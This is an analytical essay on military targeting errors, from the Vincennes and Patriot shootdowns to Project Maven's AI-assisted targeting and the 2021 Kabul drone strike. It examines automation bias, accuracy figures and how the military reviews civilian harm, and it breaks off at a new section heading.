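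Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. On that view, a pilot had to show that his aircraft was harmless, and an airline pilot had few ways to do so. The ship addressed warnings to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14" on a military frequency. It also called on the civil distress frequency, but the investigators thought the airline's pilot was probably too busy during the climb to be listening. They added that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Rogers still took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

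The crew's experience also gave them reason to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in Oman in a single week that July. The crews were learning from aircraft that had seemed suspicious enough to challenge, which made military aircraft seem much more common than they were.

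Events on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, make Crowe's argument harder to accept. Its crew tracked the same aircraft, read its Mode III code and saw it climbing. Some of them concluded that it was a "Haj flight", their name for the regular service from Bandar Abbas. The captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat, partly because an F-14 was poorly suited to attacking ships. People on the Sides had therefore independently reached the right answer before the launch, but nobody passed it to the Vincennes. One sailor said he had told the officer running the Sides's control room about the Haj flight, but the officer did not recall hearing it. The Sides was not in a gun battle, though, so its crew had more attention to spare.

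Critics of the investigation have focused on how the Vincennes came to be in that position. Carlson later wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine that Rogers had been too aggressive. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the ship had been in Iranian territorial waters when it fired, a fact the published report had left out. If Rogers had not pursued the gunboats so far, he would have had fewer distractions and possibly more time. John Buche, a State Department official at the time of the shootdown, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that the government had been in "full damage-control mode."

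### Correcting the record, then the ship

Twenty-five minutes after the launch, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. Nearly eight hours after the launch, the task force first reported that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. President Reagan acknowledged in a statement that day that the ship appeared to have shot down an airliner, and called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988).

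The false details took longer to correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, that it was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and that it was outside its normal corridor. Navy analysts had sent preliminary results from the tapes by 9 July, but the Pentagon did not publicly correct the account until 19 August, 47 days after the shootdown.

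Fogarty's team recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators also asked for exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, and for a study of stress in ships' control rooms. These were good proposals because each addressed a specific failure, but the report set no dates for carrying them out.

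The Navy later funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built prototype displays that kept an aircraft's recent movements on screen and listed the evidence for and against its suspected identity. Showing the evidence against matters because a crew that has decided an aircraft is an F-14 may not look for signs that it is an airliner, however clear the screen is. Others thought the focus on stress was too narrow, and a 1992 thesis republished by The Black Vault looked at organisational causes instead.

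Ships' crews still make such errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

### How Patriot decided that something was a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where soldiers watch the screens. Its computer sorts each object the radar tracks into a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar signals). It uses the object's flight path and other features, including whether it answers IFF (identification friend or foe) signals.

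Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft, including friendly ones. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, called its rules "brittle" because they could not handle ambiguous cases.

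There is still a good argument for using automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because people cannot work out an interception fast enough. Defending against these missiles was Patriot's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

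Earlier tests had shown the danger to friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) described a 1988 exercise with simulated jamming of IFF and radio, in which Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets half the time when they strayed into the missile zone. The rate fell to 6% when IFF was working.

A 1995 simulation study examined the effect of giving crews a little more time to check aircraft before firing. Friendly aircraft that left their expected routes did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft by 86% without letting any additional hostile aircraft through. But this only works if the crew knows it is looking at an aircraft, because a crew that expects a missile to hit within the minute cannot wait that long.

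### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

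The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's ordinary descent matched them. If the Patriot crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

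The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, also blamed the IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew's IFF check was not independent evidence, because the computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify the track as a missile. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were seeing the effect of the same fault again. Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF code that every coalition aircraft also used, might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Better contact with battalion headquarters might also have helped, but the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way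 from the United States. As a result, the battery reached headquarters only through a radio relay and had a poor picture of the aircraft around it.

A day or so later, the pilot of an American F-16 found a Patriot radar locked on to him, took it for part of an enemy missile system, and fired, disabling the radar. UPI cited a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system unattended in automatic mode. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot mistook friendly forces for an attacker and had little time to check.

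On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, shot one down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describe how units strengthened one another's confidence in a mistaken identification. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

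Hawley's account differs on two points. He wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The Patriot interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted spot, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. He also wrote that the officer at the command centre had not meant to order a launch when he told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, but only wanted them to be prepared.

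On either account, the agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and software and were passing their conclusions to one another.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors had been launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile. Its officers had more time because they were further back. They had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held their fire. Riggs relied heavily on unnamed soldiers for his account of that night, though he had been embedded with the battalion earlier and had seen false alarms himself. An exact reconstruction is nearly impossible because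 none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

The speed check would have exposed an aircraft that the computer had mistaken for a missile. But if interference had created a false track, its speed might also have matched a missile's. The crew would then have needed a different kind of sensor, or a link to someone who knew where the F/A-18s were. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the airborne warning planes and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably share and match what they were tracking, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

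### What changed in eleven days

British officers acknowledged the loss of the Tornado on the day it happened and promised to prevent it from happening again, according to PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003). Soon afterwards, British Group Captain Simon Dobb announced that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement. Less than two weeks before White died, Dobb assured his crews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported.

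The main change on record was to the launchers. Hawley wrote that commanders had batteries put them on standby while leaving the rest of the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify a track and select it for engagement, but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted each engagement checked again before firing.

But the new step gave that person no new information and did not change the computer's classifications. It also created a danger, because making a launcher ready while the system was in automatic mode was the same as ordering it to fire. According to Hawley, the officer on 2 April either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

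The two errors also had different causes, so fixing the first might not have prevented the second. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have protected the Tornado but done nothing about false ballistic missile tracks. The Army already had reports of such false tracks. Before the war, a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles on its screens, and the Army later admitted in an internal briefing that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs watched a battalion officer there write daily reports about the problem. Once, as soldiers stared at a missile symbol, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly fired on an F/A-18.

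The delay was longer than the eleven days suggest, because some units had detected the false tracks weeks before anyone died. That knowledge did not spread beyond those units, and White's father complained that the pilots had never received a warning either.

The commanders could not have known the full causes of the Tornado's loss within days, and they could not turn Patriot off while Iraq was firing missiles at Kuwait. But if Hawley is right about how crews were operating, they did know that a battery in automatic mode had fired on a friendly aircraft. They could have ordered crews to take a few seconds to read a target's speed and height aloud before making a launcher ready.

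After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, imposed a much blunter rule that required batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign. Hawley thought the rule had effectively taken Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction harmed nobody.

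The crews' behaviour changed sooner than the software. According to Riggs's sources, the day after shooting down White, the same battery saw 15 missile symbols at once, having lost contact with the command centre. They said it was still allowed to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The symbols were probably friendly aircraft.

### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a "substantial success" in Iraq. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past as many as 62 Patriot units. The board estimated that Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could cause a tragedy.

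Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. That rate somewhat understates the risk from Patriot, because the batteries could not fire freely after the second loss. If the sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days, about 19,000 came before that loss, and the rate was closer to one in 9,500. This was still a small risk for a pilot deciding whether to fly.

An operator looking at a missile symbol, however, needs to know how likely the symbol is to be right. Patriot made 11 engagements in the campaign, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Suppose that the system detects all nine real missiles and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the 41,000 sorties as missiles. The share of its alarms that are real is then 9 / (9 + 41,000*f*). If *f* is one in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms and only 18% of all alarms are real. If *f* is one in 10,000, the system is right about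 99.99% of friendly flights, but only 69% of its alarms are real and almost a third are still false.

The board's ratio of roughly 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile therefore helps explain the errors more than it excuses them, and it is a reason to demand better evidence before firing. The board seems to have recognized this, since it called Patriot's largely automatic procedures a poor match for the conditions and recommended more operator control.

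Counting only the aircraft hit also leaves out the false alarms that crews caught. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, only about 4% of the missile symbols in the campaign were real threats. Crews evidently recognised most of the false ones, so the software's error rate was far higher than one would infer from the number of losses.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all, given that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The question was reasonable, but a ban on firing at aircraft would not by itself have saved either jet, because both Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles.

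### Supervising an automated system

Hawley joined the Army's review of the 2003 losses after General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody can do this reliably. An operator who mainly watches loses track of the wider situation, takes longer to notice a fault, and then has only seconds to work out what is happening. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

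He blamed the Army's training in particular. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them less because it believed automation made the job easier. Crews practised "rote drills" and seldom faced situations in which the computer was wrong, so they, like the software, handled unfamiliar situations badly.

Hawley had a stake in being proved right, because he had given similar warnings in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a memoir of ignored advice tends to leave out warnings that came to nothing. But the Army's board also criticised the rote drills, and the British inquiry separately found that training had taught crews to trust the system and had not covered false alarms. Controlled experiments have since tested how often people catch such errors.

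The Vincennes shows that involving operators more, as the Defense Science Board recommended, is not enough. Its crew classified the aircraft, debated it on the voice net and decided when to fire, yet they overrode correct data. Trusting the computer more would have saved the airliner but made the Patriot errors worse. In all these cases, officers acted on a label, "F-14" or "missile", without looking at the measurements behind it. Those measurements were right on the Vincennes but may have been wrong at the Patriot batteries, so the Patriot crews also needed a source outside their own system.

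| Case | Decision time | Checking time | Acknowledgement and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 7 minutes from first detection | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain; under 30 seconds for the reported descent | Loss admitted the same day, false details after 47 days; display changes recommended after 25 days |
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Part of the same minute | Loss admitted the same day; launchers on standby soon afterwards; findings published after nearly 14 months |
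| F/A-18 | Probably well under a minute | Seconds | Findings published after 20 months; authority to fire withdrawn soon after the loss |

The deeper fixes to Patriot took much longer. By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight to firing decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. The Air Force still controlled every shot. But the Army had not lengthened training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. American law had long required a human decision before some missile defences could fire, and this requirement was a forerunner of today's rules on autonomous weapons. Hawley found that officials often considered it met if someone was sitting at the console. In operational tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when a test departed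 from its script.

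## Project Maven: what the software does and its record since 2017

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses software to label objects in pictures, much as a computer labeled radar tracks for the Patriot crews of 2003. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been filming far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. The project has since produced the main software the US military uses to find and manage targets.

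People use the name "Maven" for two things, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. One is a set of recognition models that mark objects in images. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform, which shows those marks alongside other intelligence and carries a target through to a strike. The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and probably about 80,000 a year later.

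Much of the public record on Project Maven's software and its use comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from a book on the project, Manson (2026) describes how its first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed barely tested software into real wars. Cukor thought the software would improve, and troops would learn to use it, only if they had it in combat.

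### From an image to a strike

A recognition model learns from many images in which people have labelled the objects. In a new image, it draws a box around anything that resembles a class it has learned, such as a truck. The first Maven models processed each video frame separately, so a box could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the flicker distracted operators. The team also had to decide what the mark should look like, since a solid blob over a person might hide a weapon on their shoulder.

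A box labelled "truck" means only that part of the image resembles the trucks in the training data. It leaves open who is inside and whether anyone may lawfully attack it. Staff have to answer those questions in the Maven Smart System, where a target goes through roughly these steps:

1. A possible target appears in a yellow box, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label.
2. A user nominates the target by moving it into a workflow for commanders to consider.
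3. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
5. The chosen unit attacks, and analysts examine the damage and store their assessment on the same platform.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Copying by hand is slow and causes mistakes, but it also means people handle the information several times and might notice a problem. Manson told Hendrix that humans took part in this process at six points. In 2023 and 2024, the software was replacing them at three of those points and leaving them to supervise at a fourth, though commanders still made the final decision.

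### The language model

Since late 2024, Palantir has offered Anthropic's Claude on the military's classified networks, and by 2026 Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, or set up assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the recognition models. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action.

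Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the work around finding targets in imagery but do not find the targets themselves. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports, citing people familiar with American operations in Iran, that Claude had sifted satellite and signals data to flag potential targets. Both accounts could be right if Claude was sorting detections that other software had made. The difference affects how long checking takes. An analyst can compare a detection box with the image underneath in a few seconds, but would need much longer to retrace a pattern drawn from thousands of detections.

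Claude's place in the system is uncertain. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. A replacement would make different mistakes, so staff who had learned where Claude was unreliable would have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

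### How often Maven recognises things correctly

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80% accuracy in the first combat trials. Special operators in Somalia received models that same month, but found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The lowest figures also come from the book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

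| When | Task and conditions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, vehicles and buildings in drone video, Middle East | About 80% correct after a week |
| From December 2017 | Detections in drone video, Somalia | More than half wrong |
| First generation of models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Public by 2024 | Object recognition in tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% |

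People still quote the 60% figure, though it is now old. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published a newer one, and vision models have improved a great deal since. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) reported that accuracy could still fall below 30% in deserts like western Iraq's, where weather can quickly change the landscape. That figure may repeat an older measurement. It is also hard to reconcile with accounts that Maven's training images came mostly from deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also reduce accuracy.

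The effect of a 60% recognition rate depends on how analysts use the software. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, and analysts who search every image themselves find 84. If Maven also searches the images and its misses are unrelated to theirs, the analysts will miss about six of the 40 tanks that Maven misses (16%), so together they find about 94. But if the analysts look only where Maven has drawn a box, they can find at most 60, fewer than the 84 they would find alone.

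The second arrangement is more realistic, because nobody has time to search every image. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without Maven, then, nobody would look at most images, which is a strong argument for using it to find things.

False alarms matter more for civilians than misses do, but the 60% figure does not measure false alarms. The only published figure that clearly measures them is the early one from Somalia, where more than half of the detections were wrong.

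Engineers have sometimes corrected the models quickly. Early models struggled with snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. Later, soldiers in an exercise noticed that a model was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. These corrections were fast because users could see the failures. If a model wrongly marks a family's car as a military vehicle, users won't see the error unless someone finds out afterwards who was in the car.

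### A thousand targets a day

The best-known figures for speed come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) describes these as targets the system could "process", which is a weaker claim because staff may process a target and then reject it.

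Either way, the 5,000 figure refers to capacity rather than actual strikes. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of 600 a day. Manson cautioned that even the first day's total may not have been due to AI. Hitting targets also requires enough aircraft and bombs.

The baseline of under 100 is also puzzling. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, so if only one in ten attacked a target, they would have attacked more than 130 a day without Maven. The official may have meant dynamic targets, or the output of a single headquarters. Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, similarly spoke of a system that could "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

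The staffing claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) reported that about 20 people had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff.

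Probasco was studying how the army built the software, and did not define "performance" or give an error rate. The corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The exercises began with simulations and ended with soldiers firing live rounds at practice targets, where there were no civilians to mistake for fighters. The comparison therefore shows that a small team can process targets quickly, but not how many of those targets would have been wrong in a real war.

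A hundredfold cut in staff may reduce checking by much less than a hundredfold. Cukor said that before such software, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A team of 20 that never had to gather data could do a third as much. These are an advocate's round numbers, so the estimate is rough.

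The loss grows if commanders use the time saved to handle more targets. Army leaders hoped that a unit could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Probasco presented this as a goal, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described it with similar caution. By 2025, according to Airwars, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was saying Maven could already do this. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target.

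An artillery officer recalled starting as a sceptic but ending up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. One officer's memory doesn't show how common this was. On the busiest recorded day of its support to Ukraine, the corps sent the Ukrainians 267 "points of interest", far below the stated capacity. On some other days it sent about 70.

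### Barisha, October 2019

The clearest case linking Maven to reported civilian deaths happened during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat, a farm worker, was travelling home with two friends, about 300 metres from Baghdadi's compound. Shabibi (2026) describes what happened next in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, drawing on Manson's book. Most American sensors were pointing at the compound, and human observers had missed the men's vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

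Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that the people in it were a threat, and no public evidence suggests that the software made that judgement. But the men might have got home if Maven hadn't drawn the vehicle to the attention of a commander who was in the middle of a dangerous raid and had little reason to expect olive-press workers to be driving past.

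The vehicle at Barisha might equally have carried fighters who would attack the American troops. In Somalia, Maven had won over some doubters by spotting a person hidden in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Commanders want such warnings. At Barisha the software also found something people had missed, but the commander still had to establish who was in the vehicle.

No public figure exists for how long the commander had to decide or check. The military rejected Barakat's claim, so it has acknowledged no error to correct. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, more than six years after the attack.

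### A strike that nobody can trace

A later case shows why such links are hard to establish. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

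The military accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been at fault, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it. The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described, which makes the first answer hard to believe.

The air force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to the family nearly a year later, and the Pentagon did not publish its admission until the summer of 2025. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. Engineers cannot use an investigation's findings to correct a recognition model if investigators never ask whether one was involved.

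### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders cannot tell which strikes Maven helped with, so the journalist Namir Shabibi compared the periods before and after the software arrived in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, when American special forces at Baledogle airbase received it. The totals below come from Bot Mutiny, a news site that summarised Shabibi's article without examining the underlying records. The deaths per strike are calculated from those totals.

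| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians reported killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from strikes becoming deadlier.

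The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could well be due to chance. The share went from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities in 2017. Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, as Oladipo (2026) also notes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. An analyst from an American strike cell told a reporter supported by the Rainforest Journalism Fund that a strike in Afghanistan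 normally had to meet five conditions, but that fewer applied in Africa. These changes could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike, even if the software had no effect.

Looking only at deaths per strike could hide Maven's effect, because the project was meant to find more targets and may have caused some of the increase in strikes. But the operators in Somalia disconnected the first version and only gradually resumed using it, and Maven can hardly have driven much of the rise while it was switched off. Monthly figures would help, because a jump in early or mid-2017 would point to the rules, while a later, slower rise would at least be compatible with Maven.

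Several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that a broad count can wrongly attribute some to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from reports it considers fair or that American forces have confirmed. American forces have confirmed only five deaths. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 deaths in only four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 since 2007, so they probably include weaker allegations.

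Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. But the comparison could not have detected a reduction, because looser rules might have hidden it. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that isolating AI's role is nearly impossible while the Pentagon keeps its use of AI secret.

### The case that Maven makes strikes more accurate

Maven's supporters often cite past mistakes to make their case, though such claims are easy to make in hindsight. After an American drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team blamed the delay in putting AI on drone feeds and said the victims would otherwise have lived. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". In the tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, the machine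 did worse than humans, contrary to the same member's claim that a machine "can't be worse than a human".

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say it will save lives never explain how. Kraus considers this easy to answer, since software can quickly spot civilians whom people might miss. That is plausible, because a model that detects a hidden fighter could also detect a child walking towards a target, if someone had trained it to do so and the crew saw the mark in time.

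The argument is stronger for mistakes in handling information than for mistakes in identifying targets. In Afghanistan in 2001, a targeting device's battery ran out and the device reset to its own position when it came back on, so the strike hit the American troops who had called it in. Software that sends coordinates directly from the map to the aircraft, and shows friendly troops on the same screen, should prevent some errors of this kind. An earlier Palantir system in Afghanistan showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times, which apparently nobody had worked out before.

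Supporters also say that the platform could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, which lets reviewers follow each step. This would improve on paper files and scattered systems, but only if the military kept the tags and consulted them after a strike. In al-Rawi's case, the military could not say whether AI had been involved.

The Pentagon could test the main claim directly by running current models on its video of past strikes, including those that killed civilians and the many more that did not. Engineers could then count how often the software marked civilians in time to affect the strike, and how often it marked people who were not there. No such results seem to be public.

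## How the United States reviews civilian harm, from the 2021 Kabul strike to the cuts of 2025

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 is one of the best-documented American targeting errors. Nobody has attributed it to AI, and a member of the Maven team said AI would have prevented it. The strike therefore gives a baseline for how people working from video and ordinary intelligence reports can get a target wrong, and for how long the military takes to admit it. It also helped bring about a Pentagon programme to prevent such errors, which the department largely dismantled in 2025.

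### Eight hours watching the wrong car

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports then warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August, American drone crews began following a white Corolla that had stopped near a building they linked to Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

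The crews watched him for about eight hours. They thought his laptop bag resembled the one used in the airport bombing, and when he loaded water containers for his family, they took the containers for explosives. Just before 5 p.m. he pulled into the courtyard of his home, and a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

| Date | Step | Days after the strike |
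|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2021 | Central Command announces that it has hit a car bomb, then acknowledges reports of civilian deaths | 0 |
| 1 September | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls it a "righteous strike" | 3 |
| 10 September | The New York Times publishes evidence that the driver was an aid worker carrying water | 12 |
| 17 September | General Kenneth McKenzie, head of Central Command, admits the mistake | 19 |
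| 3 November | The Air Force inspector general presents his findings | 66 |
| 13 December | The Pentagon confirms that nobody will be punished | 106 |

Military analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to documents the Times obtained through a lawsuit in 2023. Their assessment did not establish that the car was harmless, and commanders continued to defend the choice of target for more than two weeks.

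The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Reviewers later saw a child in video from two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a crew under pressure could easily have missed the child. CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians at the site, but only seconds before the missile hit.

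The crews had eight hours to check the target, a long time for a dynamic strike, but the extra time did not help. Once they believed they were following a bomber, each new stop and container made them more confident. Additional drones gave them more views of the same behaviour but no separate source of information. The Times's reporters interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and obtained security-camera footage of him filling the containers at his office. A strike team could hardly have contacted his employer, but it could have assigned one person to argue that he was innocent.

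Software might have spotted the child in time, but it would have helped less with the main mistake, because a model that correctly labelled the cargo as containers would not have identified what was in them.

### What an assessment involves

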